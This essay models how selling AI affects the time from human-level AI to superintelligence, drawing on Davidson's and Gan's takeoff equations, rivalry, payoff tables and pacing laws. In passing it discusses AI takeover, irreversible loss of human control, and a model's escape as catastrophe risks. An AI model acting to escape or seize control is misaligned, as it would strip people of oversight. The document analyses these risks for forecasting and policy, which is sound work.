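The argument is strongest against a takeoff inside a sealed data centre, and weaker against one in a company with some access to the outside world. People learn a trade in a few years, from far fewer examples than the internet provides for programming. An AI that learned equally well might need only a few dozen partner companies rather than customers across the whole economy. Reed replies that developers can't find such a learning method without a wide range of real problems to test it on. But they already have many real problems in software, science and office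 work. The main dispute is whether these are varied enough, and no experiment has settled it.

Cunningham and colleagues count dependence on data among the best arguments against acceleration, and think an AI that excels only at research might remain poor at learning in new environments. But they think such an AI, while trying to improve its benchmark scores, could also discover a method that learns from very few examples during use. Narrow progress would then quickly turn into broad progress. They also think AI could help design the training environments in which later models practise. Reed describes engineers building these environments one at a time, each to fix a single failure.

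Recent results are inconclusive. AI's strength in mathematics fits Reed's view, because a computer can check a formal proof step by step. The rise in AI's pass rate on the Remote Labor Index is harder to reconcile with that view, since the index's freelance projects include floor plans and advertisements, which can't be checked automatically. But developers were selling AI to many thousands of businesses at the same time and buying training data from specialist companies, so the rise doesn't show that AI could have learned this work in isolation.

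Sales may also produce less data than the equations assume. Customers often don't want a developer to learn from their private records, and developers can seldom tell from a chatbot request whether the advice worked. Companies that hold detailed records of their own work could charge for them, and Reed thinks this would give them more power than they realise.

A developer could collect practice data without selling AI, by opening its own factories and paying workers to wear cameras and motion sensors. Reed thinks this may well happen, but he doesn't think it defeats his argument, because running factories is also slow and expensive. The developer would still need customers or investors to pay for them.

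## Whether commercial use lengthens or shortens the period

Commercial use could shorten the transition period by paying for more compute, by drawing in rivals that push one another to move faster, and by leaving developers with a large stock of chips that they can switch from serving customers to research. It could lengthen the period because chips can't be used for research while they serve customers, because developers that expand early use up the easiest gains before AI reaches human level, and because governments that see what AI products can do may slow AI down.

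If the period lasts about a year and a half, most of these effects lengthen or shorten it by a few months. Growth in total compute matters more, but sales during so short a period pay for little of it because data centres take years to build. In a period of three years or more, sales can determine how long it lasts.

### The start of the period and its length

Sales affect both when human-level AI arrives and how long the transition from there to superintelligence takes, and they can bring the arrival forward while lengthening the transition. In Christiano's slow takeoff, weaker AI changes the world early, so AI makes more progress before human level than it would in a fast takeoff. Suppose that if nobody sold AI, developers would reach human-level AI in 2034 and superintelligence in 2035. If sales bring those dates forward to 2028 and 2031, the transition takes three years instead of one,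 but superintelligence still arrives four years sooner.

Alexander makes the same point with two graphs on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. In one, AI gradually takes over the work of AI research. In the other, it contributes little until a single insight makes it as capable as people. The line for the gradual takeoff is higher at every date.

Commercial use could lengthen the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence and still make superintelligence arrive sooner. That would give more time to safety researchers who hope to use human-level AI to study stronger AI, but less to governments that want years to prepare their labour markets.

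### Davidson's 2023 model

Tom Davidson built the best-known model in which commercial value speeds up AI. In a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, he used it to study how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily automate all of them. AI can "readily" automate a task if organisations would profit from adapting their work to it, they could do so within a year if they made it a priority, and there are enough chips to run the copies. Davidson estimated that AI at the 20% mark could add about $10 trillion a year to world output.

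The model measures progress by effective compute, which is the compute used in the largest training run multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. It rises with better algorithms, cheaper chips and more spending. Davidson guessed that AI able to do every task would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do a fifth of them, though he thought anything from ten times to 100 million times was plausible.

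With human effort alone, crossing that gap takes about eight years in a simple version of the model and 12 in a version with more bottlenecks. Letting AI automate part of the research and the wider economy cuts this to five years. Davidson also ran many simulations with different inputs. The median was about three years, with one-tenth of the simulations taking less than 0.8 years and one-tenth more than 12.5.

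Spending in the model rises when investors notice what AI is worth, a date Alexander calls the "wakeup time". Before it, only a few risk-takers pay for large training runs. Afterwards, investment grows roughly as fast as munitions spending does in wartime. Davidson guessed that this would happen around 2034, but within months of the report Alexander thought that was far too late.

Heavy early investment brings powerful AI sooner but can lengthen the crossing. In Davidson's simple version, effective compute first grows about fivefold a year, partly because the largest training run takes a rising share of the world's AI chips. Once that share reaches its limit, growth falls to about 2.5-fold a year. Crossing a 10,000-fold gap takes 5.7 years at the faster rate and 10 years at the slower one. Davidson's figure of eight years includes growth at both rates, so the crossing would have taken 10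 years if investors had raised the share to its limit beforehand. Most of his simulations that finish in under a year combine a small gap with plenty of room to raise the share.

Davidson's three years end when AI can do every cognitive task as well as a professional. That is human level, so the transition period begins there. He guessed that going from human level to superintelligence would take less than a year, mainly because such AI would raise the effort going into software research more than tenfold, and software efficiency was already doubling about once a year.

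The surge in spending came about a decade earlier than Davidson guessed in 2023, and most AI safety forecasters now expect full automation much sooner than 2043, his model's median date. The leading developers have also used up part of the room for growth he described, although they still had only a minority of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

AI has also advanced less evenly than a measure based on the whole economy assumes. Davidson estimates that AI that had automated 1% of cognitive tasks would add about $500 billion a year to world output. OpenAI's and Anthropic's customers alone would account for that much only if they gained nearly $5 for every dollar they pay. Yet AI already speeds up progress at Anthropic by perhaps 1.7 times. Davidson expected AI research to be easier to automate than other work, which cut his median estimate of the takeoff's length from about four years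 to three. If the gap between AI research and other work is as wide as it now looks, AI could take over most AI research before it can do a fifth of the economy's work, and his measure would miss much of the takeoff.

His model also leaves out training data and the delays in training and releasing AI, the limits that Reed and Ord stress.

### Dividing compute and enlarging it

A simpler equation can test most of the channels. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models the stretch from the Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI, which ends somewhat before superintelligence. Capability rises from 0 to 1 over that stretch, at this pace:

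pace = research productivity × √(research compute)

Research productivity depends on the AI's capability and rises tenfold between the two milestones. Total compute doubles every six months, so when research gets a constant share, the square root of research compute doubles every year. Gan gives research half of the compute and sets the length at 18 months, a figure from the AI Futures Project.

Reaching the end takes a fixed amount of accumulated research capacity, meaning the square root of research compute added up month by month. For a constant research share x, the length in months, T, satisfies

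√(x / 0.5) × (2^(T/12) − 1) = 2^(18/12) − 1 ≈ 1.83

At a share of 25%, the square root is 0.707, so 2^(T/12) is 3.59 and T is 22.1 months. The table gives results for other shares and growth rates. Only the 18 months in the first row comes from Gan. I calculated the rest from the equation, and they show how one model behaves and are not forecasts.

| Research share | Total compute | Length in months |
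|---|---|---|
| 50% | Doubles every six months | 18.0 |
| 90% | Doubles every six months | 14.9 |
| 25% | Doubles every six months | 22.1 |
| 10% | Doubles every six months | 28.2 |
| 50% | Doubles every four months | 15.2 |
| 50% | Doubles every nine months | 20.7 |
| 50% | Does not grow | 31.7 |

As a check, a research share of 0.85% gives 46.9 months, which matches a figure that Gan does publish.

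Serving customers lengthens the period less than the loss of research chips suggests. A developer that cuts research from half of its compute to a quarter takes four months longer to reach superintelligence, and one that cuts it to a tenth takes ten months longer. If total compute stops growing, the period lengthens by nearly 14 months.

A chip gained through growth shortens the period no more than a chip diverted from serving customers. If a developer's compute doubled on the first day, the period would last 14.4 months, the same as if the developer had raised research's share from half of its compute to all of it. Growth matters more because it can add more compute. Over 18 months it multiplies compute eightfold, while a developer that already gives research half of its compute can at most double that share.

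This gives a rough test of whether selling AI shortens the period. The period lasts 18 months for a developer that gives research 90% of its compute and doubles its compute every year. It also lasts 18 months for one that gives research 50% and doubles its compute every six months. Selling AI therefore leaves the length unchanged if it cuts the research share from 90% to 50% and raises annual growth in compute from twofold to fourfold. If it raises growth by less, the period gets longer.

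Selling early also delays a developer less than selling late, because compute keeps growing. The last six months of the 18 supply about 45% of the research capacity, and the first six only 23%. Halving the research share for the first six months delays the finish by less than a month, while halving it from month 12 onward delays it by two months.

### Which assumptions drive the result

The size of the rise in research productivity, tenfold here, does not affect the lengths in the table as long as the first row stays at 18 months. It does affect when progress comes within the period. In Gan's calibration, capability takes about 15 months to reach the halfway point and covers the other half in the last three, so people would see little of the period's progress until near its end.

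The result depends heavily on the square-root assumption, under which 1% more research compute raises the pace by 0.5%. The next table varies that response and keeps the first case at 18 months.

| Effect of 1% more research compute on the pace | Length with a 10% research share | Length with no growth in compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 24.3 months | 23.6 months |
| 0.5% | 28.2 months | 31.7 months |
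| 1% | 31.0 months | 60.6 months |

Selling AI hardly affects the length of the transition if the pace of progress responds weakly to compute, but halting growth in compute more than triples the length if the pace responds in full proportion. Giving research only a small share of compute adds between six and 13 months in every case. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that serving customers lengthens the transition moderately, but the importance of growth in compute is much less certain.

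Gan also assumes that the growth of compute doesn't depend on what the developer earns. This leaves out the effect in dispute, which is that a developer that earns more can order more chips. The equation has no minimum time for a training run or an experiment, so it probably overstates how much extra compute would speed up the last few months, when progress is fastest.

### If a developer stopped selling

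Suppose a developer stops serving customers when the period starts and puts 95% of its compute into capability research, leaving Gan's 5% for safety research. The result depends on how long its compute keeps growing without income from customers. Gan also considers a slower period of 36 months, and the calculations below cover both periods.

| What the developer does | If the period would have lasted 18 months | If it would have lasted 36 months |
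|---|---|---|
| Keeps selling, with half of its compute in research | 18.0 | 36.0 |
| Stops selling, and compute keeps doubling every six months | 14.6 | 31.2 |
| Stops selling, and compute stops growing after a year | 14.8 | 47.3 |
| Stops selling, and compute stops growing at once | 23.0 | 87.9 |

The third row is the most realistic, because orders already placed and cash in hand could keep the compute of a developer like Anthropic growing for about a year without any sales. In the shorter period, the developer that stops selling finishes about three months early, because it is almost done by the time the lost revenue starts to matter. In the longer period, it finishes 11 months late.

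So commercial use during the period lengthens a short takeoff and can shorten a long one. How long a takeoff must be before commercial use shortens it depends on how far ahead the developer has paid for its compute. If orders and cash kept its compute growing for two years instead of one, it would finish the longer period in 33 months without selling, which is still sooner than if it sold.

Sales made before the period starts can shorten even a short takeoff. If those sales left a developer with twice the compute at the Automated Coder milestone, the period would last 14.4 months instead of 18. But early spending makes further growth harder to sustain, because it leaves fewer chips to take from other users. If compute starts twice as high but then doubles only once a year, the period lasts 17.3 months, almost as long as Gan's.

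### Turning customers' chips over to research

The chips that serve customers are a reserve for research. A developer with 50% of its compute in research and 45% with customers could raise the pace of research by 38% (√1.9) by reassigning the customers' share. A company that sells more AI has a larger reserve, so it could speed up sharply when it judges research most valuable. In Davidson's model, the room to raise the share of chips works the same way.

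Not every chip that serves customers can be switched to research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites a warning in Anthropic's prospectus that the company may hold infrastructure poorly suited to its needs. If only half of the customers' chips were useful for research, a developer that moved them on the first day would finish in 16.0 months, compared with 14.6 if all of them were useful. Waiting also reduces the gain. A developer that switched every chip at month 15, when capability is halfway, would finish in 17.2 months, saving less than a month.

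Cutting customers off would also hurt the developer, which would break contracts, lose customers to rivals and signal to everyone that it expects something large. Rationing is easier, and Anthropic already limited how much customers could use Claude in 2026 while its research share rose.

Customer use may help a developer's research even if the developer moves no chips. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes two ways this could happen. An outside company could run the developer's AI as a customer, use it to generate and filter training data, and sell the data back. The developer could also train new models on records of customers' use. The proposal describes both as loopholes in a rule that would reserve compute for customers. Because of these loopholes, the research shares in the tables understate how much of a developer's compute helps its next model.

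### What rivalry adds

Rivals can push a developer to put more of its compute into research. Anthropic devoted at least 66% to research in the first half of 2026. In Gan's equation, raising the research share from 50% to 66% shortens the period from 18 months to 16.5. Even putting all compute into research would cut less than four months from the 18, unless competition also brought in more chips.

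Rivalry also divides the world's chips among companies that repeat one another's work. If two equal developers split the compute that Gan gives to one, and neither learned from the other, each would take 22 months. To make up for the split, the extra rivalry would have to raise the share of compute each developer uses for research from 50% to 100%.

In practice, developers learn from each other. In Gan's paper on agreements between countries, the follower starts six months behind and closes about 11% of the capability gap each month by picking up the leader's methods. This learning accounts for 81% of its initial progress. Both percentages follow from assumptions about the follower's lag and the time it needs to catch up, and nobody has measured them. Selling access to a model probably speeds up this learning, since rivals can train on the model's answers.

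Google's recovery in 2026 suggests that a lead is hard to keep. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) admits to having counted Google DeepMind out because OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to have better internal models for research. Google then caught up on public benchmarks with two new Gemini models, which Tadepalli takes as evidence that help from AI is not yet decisive for progress. Google's recovery is also evidence that several companies will still be competing when the period starts. Their rivalry may then shorten the period mainly by stopping any one of them from slowing down, and less through the month or two it saves directly.

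### What products show the public

Products that millions of people use should make it harder for developers to reach superintelligence unnoticed, because employers see which jobs the AI can do and governments can test it. But the best models are not on sale. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could still argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. Including the company's internal models raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times.

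According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic for the report that alarmed forecasters in November 2026. The article says the company then redacted the most important evidence to protect its trade secrets. Commercial secrecy can therefore limit the scrutiny that commercial products attract.

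Scrutiny lengthens the period only if someone acts on it. In the table, a 10% research share gives 28 months, which is a rough guide to what a strict limit on research could add. IFP, a think tank, proposes moving compute towards serving customers if automated AI research becomes dangerous enough, which would make commercial use a deliberate way to slow AI development. So far investors have responded to impressive products much faster than lawmakers have, and the visible success of AI has probably done more to speed up its development than to slow it down.

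### How long forecasters expect the period to last

The 18 months in Gan's equation is uncertain. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project gave 1.5 years as the time from the Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI "for the sake of example", and said it was highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff. Gan notes that the project's published forecasts for this period have medians between 9 and 18 months. Their 90th percentiles range from 3.6 to 15.5 years, so even forecasters who expect a short period see a 10% chance that it lasts several times longer.

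The project's November update is more about when the period starts than how long it lasts. It uses the Superhuman AI Researcher, a milestone between the other two, at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, moved the project's forecasts only slightly earlier, and the project's most bullish author, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave a 50% chance of that milestone before 2029. By November, Lifland and colleagues all thought it would probably come in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI would arrive before 2028.

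METR's estimate was the largest single reason. Even Kokotajlo's version of the project's model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. Lifland and colleagues then extended recent trends in a straight line or at a constant growth rate, which gave dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. They also tried keeping only the simulations in their older model that matched the 1.7 figure, which gave a median of February 2027. Requiring the simulations to match a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026 as well gave later dates, because progress in those simulations was less steep than in most of the simulations that reached 1.7.

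These probabilities imply a short period. If the chance of the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is 75% and the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 is 50%, then in two-thirds of the cases where the researcher arrives in 2027, top-expert-dominating AI follows within the same calendar year. In a newer, simpler model by Davidson, which Lifland and colleagues include, superintelligence arrives in about a year if software research can accelerate without more chips.

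Others have moved in the same direction. Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano, who argued in 2018 for a slow takeoff and now sits on OpenAI's board, expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI could take control within 6 to 12 months. The large AI sales that Christiano expected did come first, but he still doesn't expect much time afterwards. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and warns against treating superintelligence that year as the baseline. Mother Jones describes the consensus among people worried about such risks as a few years rather than a few months.

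Two of Tadepalli's objections to the November forecasts bear on commercial use. The first is that METR measured the automation of AI research, while the step from there to AI that beats experts at everything may depend on data from other fields. The second is that Anthropic probably gave its researchers much more compute for experiments as AI made them more productive. According to a model Tadepalli cites, doubling the trend growth of experiment compute would raise the pace of progress by 1.24 times without extra help from AI. If so, more of the recent acceleration came from money and less from AI doing research, and a fall in revenue would slow progress more than Lifland and colleagues' figures suggest.

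Tadepalli also doubts the staff surveys behind some estimates. If AI really made each Anthropic researcher seven times as fast, the company should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was to give up 40% of their colleagues or 30% of their team's compute, which Tadepalli converts into a speed-up of about 1.3 times. But OpenAI asked them to compare the best AI with GPT-5.2, an earlier model, so the answers leave out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed.

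These forecasts mostly give a low probability to a period lasting decades. In 2023 Davidson gave a 10% chance that the run-up from 20% to full automation would take more than 20 years. Hanson's comparison with the Industrial Revolution also implies a long period, and Reed's argument may too, if AI has to learn most kinds of work by doing them. A period that long would leave time for many rounds of sales, data collection and building, and commercial use would then be one of the main influences on its length.

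A collapse in investment could also make a moderately long period very long. In Gan's equation, a period that would last 36 months takes 121 months if developers keep half of their compute in research but their total compute never grows.

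## Agreements and rules that would slow the period down

Developers and governments could also lengthen the transition on purpose. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all backed Amodei's September 2026 call for a slowdown, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Their companies have mostly carried on as before, largely for commercial reasons.

### Why waiting alone costs so much

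A developer that stops releasing better models loses customers to rivals that keep releasing them. It may also lose researchers who want to work on the strongest systems, and investors who paid for growth. If its rivals stop too, customers have no better model to switch to, and every developer can keep selling its existing models.

Suppose two developers each earn $50 billion a year from existing models. A new model costs $20 billion to build and brings in $10 billion a year from new customers. If only one developer releases a new model, it also takes $30 billion of the other's sales. The table shows what each developer earns under these invented figures, in billions of dollars, after paying for any new model.

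| | B waits | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A earns 50, B earns 50 | A earns 20, B earns 70 |
| A releases | A earns 70, B earns 20 | A earns 40, B earns 40 |

Lab A earns $20 billion more by releasing than by waiting, whatever lab B does. B faces the same choice, so both release and earn $40 billion each, when they could have earned $50 billion each by waiting. A fine of more than $20 billion for releasing would make waiting the better choice for both, but a promise with no penalty would not. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the industry as facing this kind of dilemma. Devor's *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet ‘swarm’ threat* reports that Altman told OpenAI's staff the company was open to slowing down but that he worried competitors would not coordinate.

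The example probably understates how much new models enlarge the market. If each release brought in $30 billion from new customers instead of $10 billion, each developer would earn $60 billion when both released, and neither would have a commercial reason to wait. They could have one again if each release also carried a risk of disaster that cost each developer $8 billion on average. Two releases would then leave each with $44 billion, less than the $50 billion from waiting, but a developer that released alone would still earn $82 billion.

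A joint wait also works only while no developer outside it catches up. Open models trail closed ones by about four months, so if the wait lasted longer than that and did not cover open-model developers, customers would have a cheaper alternative of similar quality.

### The letter, the accord and Amodei's plan

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures, and the blogger Simon Willison later reported 1,324. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. The signers wanted the means to slow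 down later and did not call for an immediate slowdown, so the letter would not limit sales, internal use or training.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September, also leaves all three alone. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, notes that it commits the companies to four layers of safety controls and audits but has no penalties or limit on speed.

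Amodei (2026) went further on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside each company, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and limits on the pace of the frontier. Under the speed limit, a developer that trained a much more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to make future frontier models more capable. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

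The waiting period limits only internal use. A developer could sell the new model during the wait and train its successor with help from an older one. Amodei's other proposals go further and would let regulators block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Such blocks would apply when a developer had passed capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, but Amodei gave no values for the thresholds.

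Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company also paused the general release of new frontier models and moved pretraining (the first and usually largest stage of training) of its next model from November to January. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay.

These measures would add months to the transition at most. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the Superhuman AI Researcher by about two months and top-expert-dominating AI by three and a half to five months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Both estimates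 come from the same group's modelling, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

A 60-day wait delays the takeoff by more than 60 days because the developer does its research with an older model throughout. If AI's contribution to research doubled every four months, a model two months old would contribute 71% as much as the newest one. The total delay stays modest because the older model is still good. In September, Amodei had hoped for a longer delay, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

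The six-week delay to pretraining shows that a limit can affect a developer's business much more than it affects the length of the period. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Lifland estimates that it delays dangerous capabilities by two or three days, because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods while they wait.

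*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a developer file a fingerprint of each new model version with an auditor, then use that version only for safety tests for a fixed period. This period would start at ten days and might rise to 90. Training could continue in the meantime, because a developer that had to stop training with every filing would submit fewer versions for testing. A training freeze would also let better methods accumulate, producing a larger jump when training resumed.

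### Bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the three serious bills on frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that evaluates advanced models and can block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would affect sales most directly, since developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the bill now counts AI that improves itself as a source of catastrophic risk, which could bring a developer's internal research within its scope. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste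 Maloy, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, which would have to apply to training or internal research. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, as long as the takeoff from the Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI in the AI Futures Project's example.

A fourth proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would temporarily stop work on large AI systems. According to the Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version covers systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. Until a new federal department had enough staff and had written its safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one that was not already released. Developers could keep selling systems already on the market.

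Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, was much weaker. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the government could block a model only if it could foresee the model soon causing over $1 billion of damage, or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape. Only the Commerce Department could seek a block, and it would have to ask a federal judge. The bill would also override some state laws. Amodei's November plan includes broader blocking powers and would let states go further in most areas.

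Democrats take control of Congress in 2027 and may find some Republican support, but President Trump has resisted anything that could hinder the AI industry, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

### What each kind of limit does to income and speed

A ban on selling a new model cuts a developer's income at once but may hardly slow its research. It could even speed research up if the developer used the chips that would have served customers for research instead. A limit on internal use slows research but has little effect on income. A ban on training delays the next product, but it also saves the developer a large expense, and if it applies to every developer, none of them loses customers to a newer model.

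| Measure | What it limits | Effect on income | Effect on the length of the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| July letter, September accord | Nothing | None | None |
| Amodei's 60–90-day wait | Internal use | Small | 3.5–5 months longer |
| Licences under the MONITOR Act | Sales of new models | Large while a model awaits approval | Small, or negative if chips move to research |
| Pause under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Training and new releases | Loss of new sales, but lower costs | Longer by up to the length of the pause |
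| Compute floors | Research compute | Could rise | About 15 months longer |

Compute floors are minimum shares of compute for particular uses. In an AI Futures Project example described by Gan, at least 70% goes to customers and 25% to published safety research, which leaves 5% for capability research. Gan's takeoff equation implies that this limit would lengthen an 18-month period to about 33 months. Customers would have more compute than before, so developers could slow capability research while selling more, if enough buyers wanted the extra supply.

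### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. Officials then found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had similar capabilities, and OpenAI had to delay the model's full release and offer it in restricted tiers (Fortune, 2026).

Little is publicly known about what the withdrawal cost Anthropic. The company's revenue averaged about $127 million a day in the second quarter, or roughly $2.4 billion over a period as long as the withdrawal. If the two models normally supplied a third of that and half of their users switched to Anthropic's older models, the company would have lost about $400 million, but both fractions are guesses. The withdrawal fell almost entirely in the second quarter, when revenue more than doubled, and revenue rose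 again in the third, so any lasting damage was small compared with the company's growth.

The restriction on GPT-5.6 may have helped Anthropic, since customers who wanted a stronger model did not have full access to OpenAI's newest one. A longer block on a single developer would probably have cost it much more. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from models less than six months old, and these do not become outdated in 19 days.

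### Three models of slower development

Gan published several papers in November 2026 that apply one takeoff model to rules like these. The model adds a stock of safety knowledge that grows with each month of safety research. This knowledge lowers the monthly chance of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control over AI, at every later level of capability. In the model, a year of safety research with 5% of compute cuts that monthly chance to about 36% of what it would have been. A full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe overall. Gan took the 75% from the AI Futures Project's judgements and did not estimate it from data.

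The paper on shared hazard models three developers that each choose how much compute to devote to capability research. A catastrophe at one destroys the gains of all three, and finishing earlier improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize. Racing developers finish in 18 months. Under a common rule that maximises their joint gains, they take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 4%. Removing the prize contest closes more than nine-tenths of the gap between these outcomes, so in this model rivalry drives the race much more than developers' failure to consider the harm they might do to each other. If only one developer slows down, its rivals slow only part of the way.

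The 69 months should not be taken as a forecast. Under Gan's equation, it implies that developers devote about 0.06% of compute to research, which is close to a complete halt, while total compute grows almost 3,000-fold. Gan also set the strength of the contest so that racing developers would devote half of their compute to research, so the model assumes the race it is meant to explain. The developers' payoffs leave out income from customers during the takeoff. Including it could weaken the race, because a slower developer has more chips for serving customers, or strengthen it, if customers leave whoever falls behind.

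A regulator may want both a ceiling on monthly risk and a limit on delay, so that a rival can't take the lead. Gan's paper on risk ceilings and deadlines examines when a regulator can promise both. In the paper's scenario, development may run at most 12 months late, for a total of 30 months. To meet the ceiling, safety knowledge must cut the final model's risk 57-fold, which takes at least 17 months even if all compute goes to safety research.

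In Gan's solution, a developer does safety research first and capability research later. Since its compute quadruples every year, a developer that starts a year late can repeat the full-speed path with one-eighth of its compute instead of half, and use the rest for safety. This leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, even if safety research is only just productive enough for the policy to work. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of service, all of it in the first two years.

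In the model, a developer's compute keeps growing even if it serves no customers for two years. Because the developer would earn nothing from customers in that time, investors or governments would have to pay for the chips. The larger uncertainty is how much protection a month of safety research provides, which nobody has measured. If it provides less than about 57% of what Gan assumes, no policy can fulfill both promises.

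Gan's paper on safety compute compares taking chips for extra safety research from customers with taking them from capability research. Taking them from capability research lengthens the period, while taking them from customers leaves its length unchanged. If research chips are reallocated after the takeoff so that customers get more than about 64% of all compute, customers gain a lot from an early finish and should give up chips now. Otherwise, capability research should give up chips too. With a modest loss to customers, early safety research cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%.

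The answer changes if a developer already devotes much more than half of its compute to research, because cutting a large research share causes less delay. Gan calculates that Anthropic's spending is past that point, so the cut should come from its capability research. The paper studies a single regulated developer, so it doesn't show whether that developer would lose customers to an unregulated rival.

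### Objections from competitors, customers and critics

Some critics see regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that regulating only frontier developers lets incumbents write the rules and shut others out. The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) argues that a pause is convenient for a company whose billions in revenue would continue. The payoff table supports these critics, since both developers earn more when both wait.

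Amodei's plan would spare smaller companies its costs, and he wants developers to remain liable for harm even when they obey the rules. A company that only wanted protection would have little reason to propose either. But the October draft is better evidence for the critics. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, wrote that the draft would arguably make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it already was, and that it read like business interests winning out over safety.

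In a similar complaint, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. In the payoff table, a joint wait raises the developers' profits while customers go without better models, a harm that antitrust law exists to prevent. But public support for an idea is not an agreement to act on it, and Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Amodei wrote in September that some forms of coordination would be legally challenging without government support. A law requiring every developer to wait would avoid the problem, because the companies would be obeying a rule, not making a deal.

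No American law binds developers in China. Alberto reports that Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that Xi Jinping called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook". Amodei says American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. They could keep some of a lead that size through a delay of three and a half to five months, but not through a delay of several years.

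Lifland thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years and therefore require an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show that the United States is serious. If negotiations failed, he would resume it as slowly as the race allowed. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, and relies on chip export controls to protect the lead over China. The US and Chinese governments have since set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a much weaker measure than a limit on the speed of AI development.

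Others object that Anthropic is poorly placed to call for restraint. A statement organised by the Center for AI Safety on 18 November called it "not a safe AI company", because it warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it. The organisers also cited its decision in February to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally. The payoff table would predict that decision from a developer acting alone. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, but argues that a leading company can pull others towards safer practices. He also says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds no explanation of how the company would discover this.

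Anthropic has also had public shareholders since November. Its founders' voting majority and its status as a public benefit corporation make it hard for these shareholders to force a release. But they can sell their shares, and the company needs a high share price to pay its staff in stock and raise money for its compute commitments.

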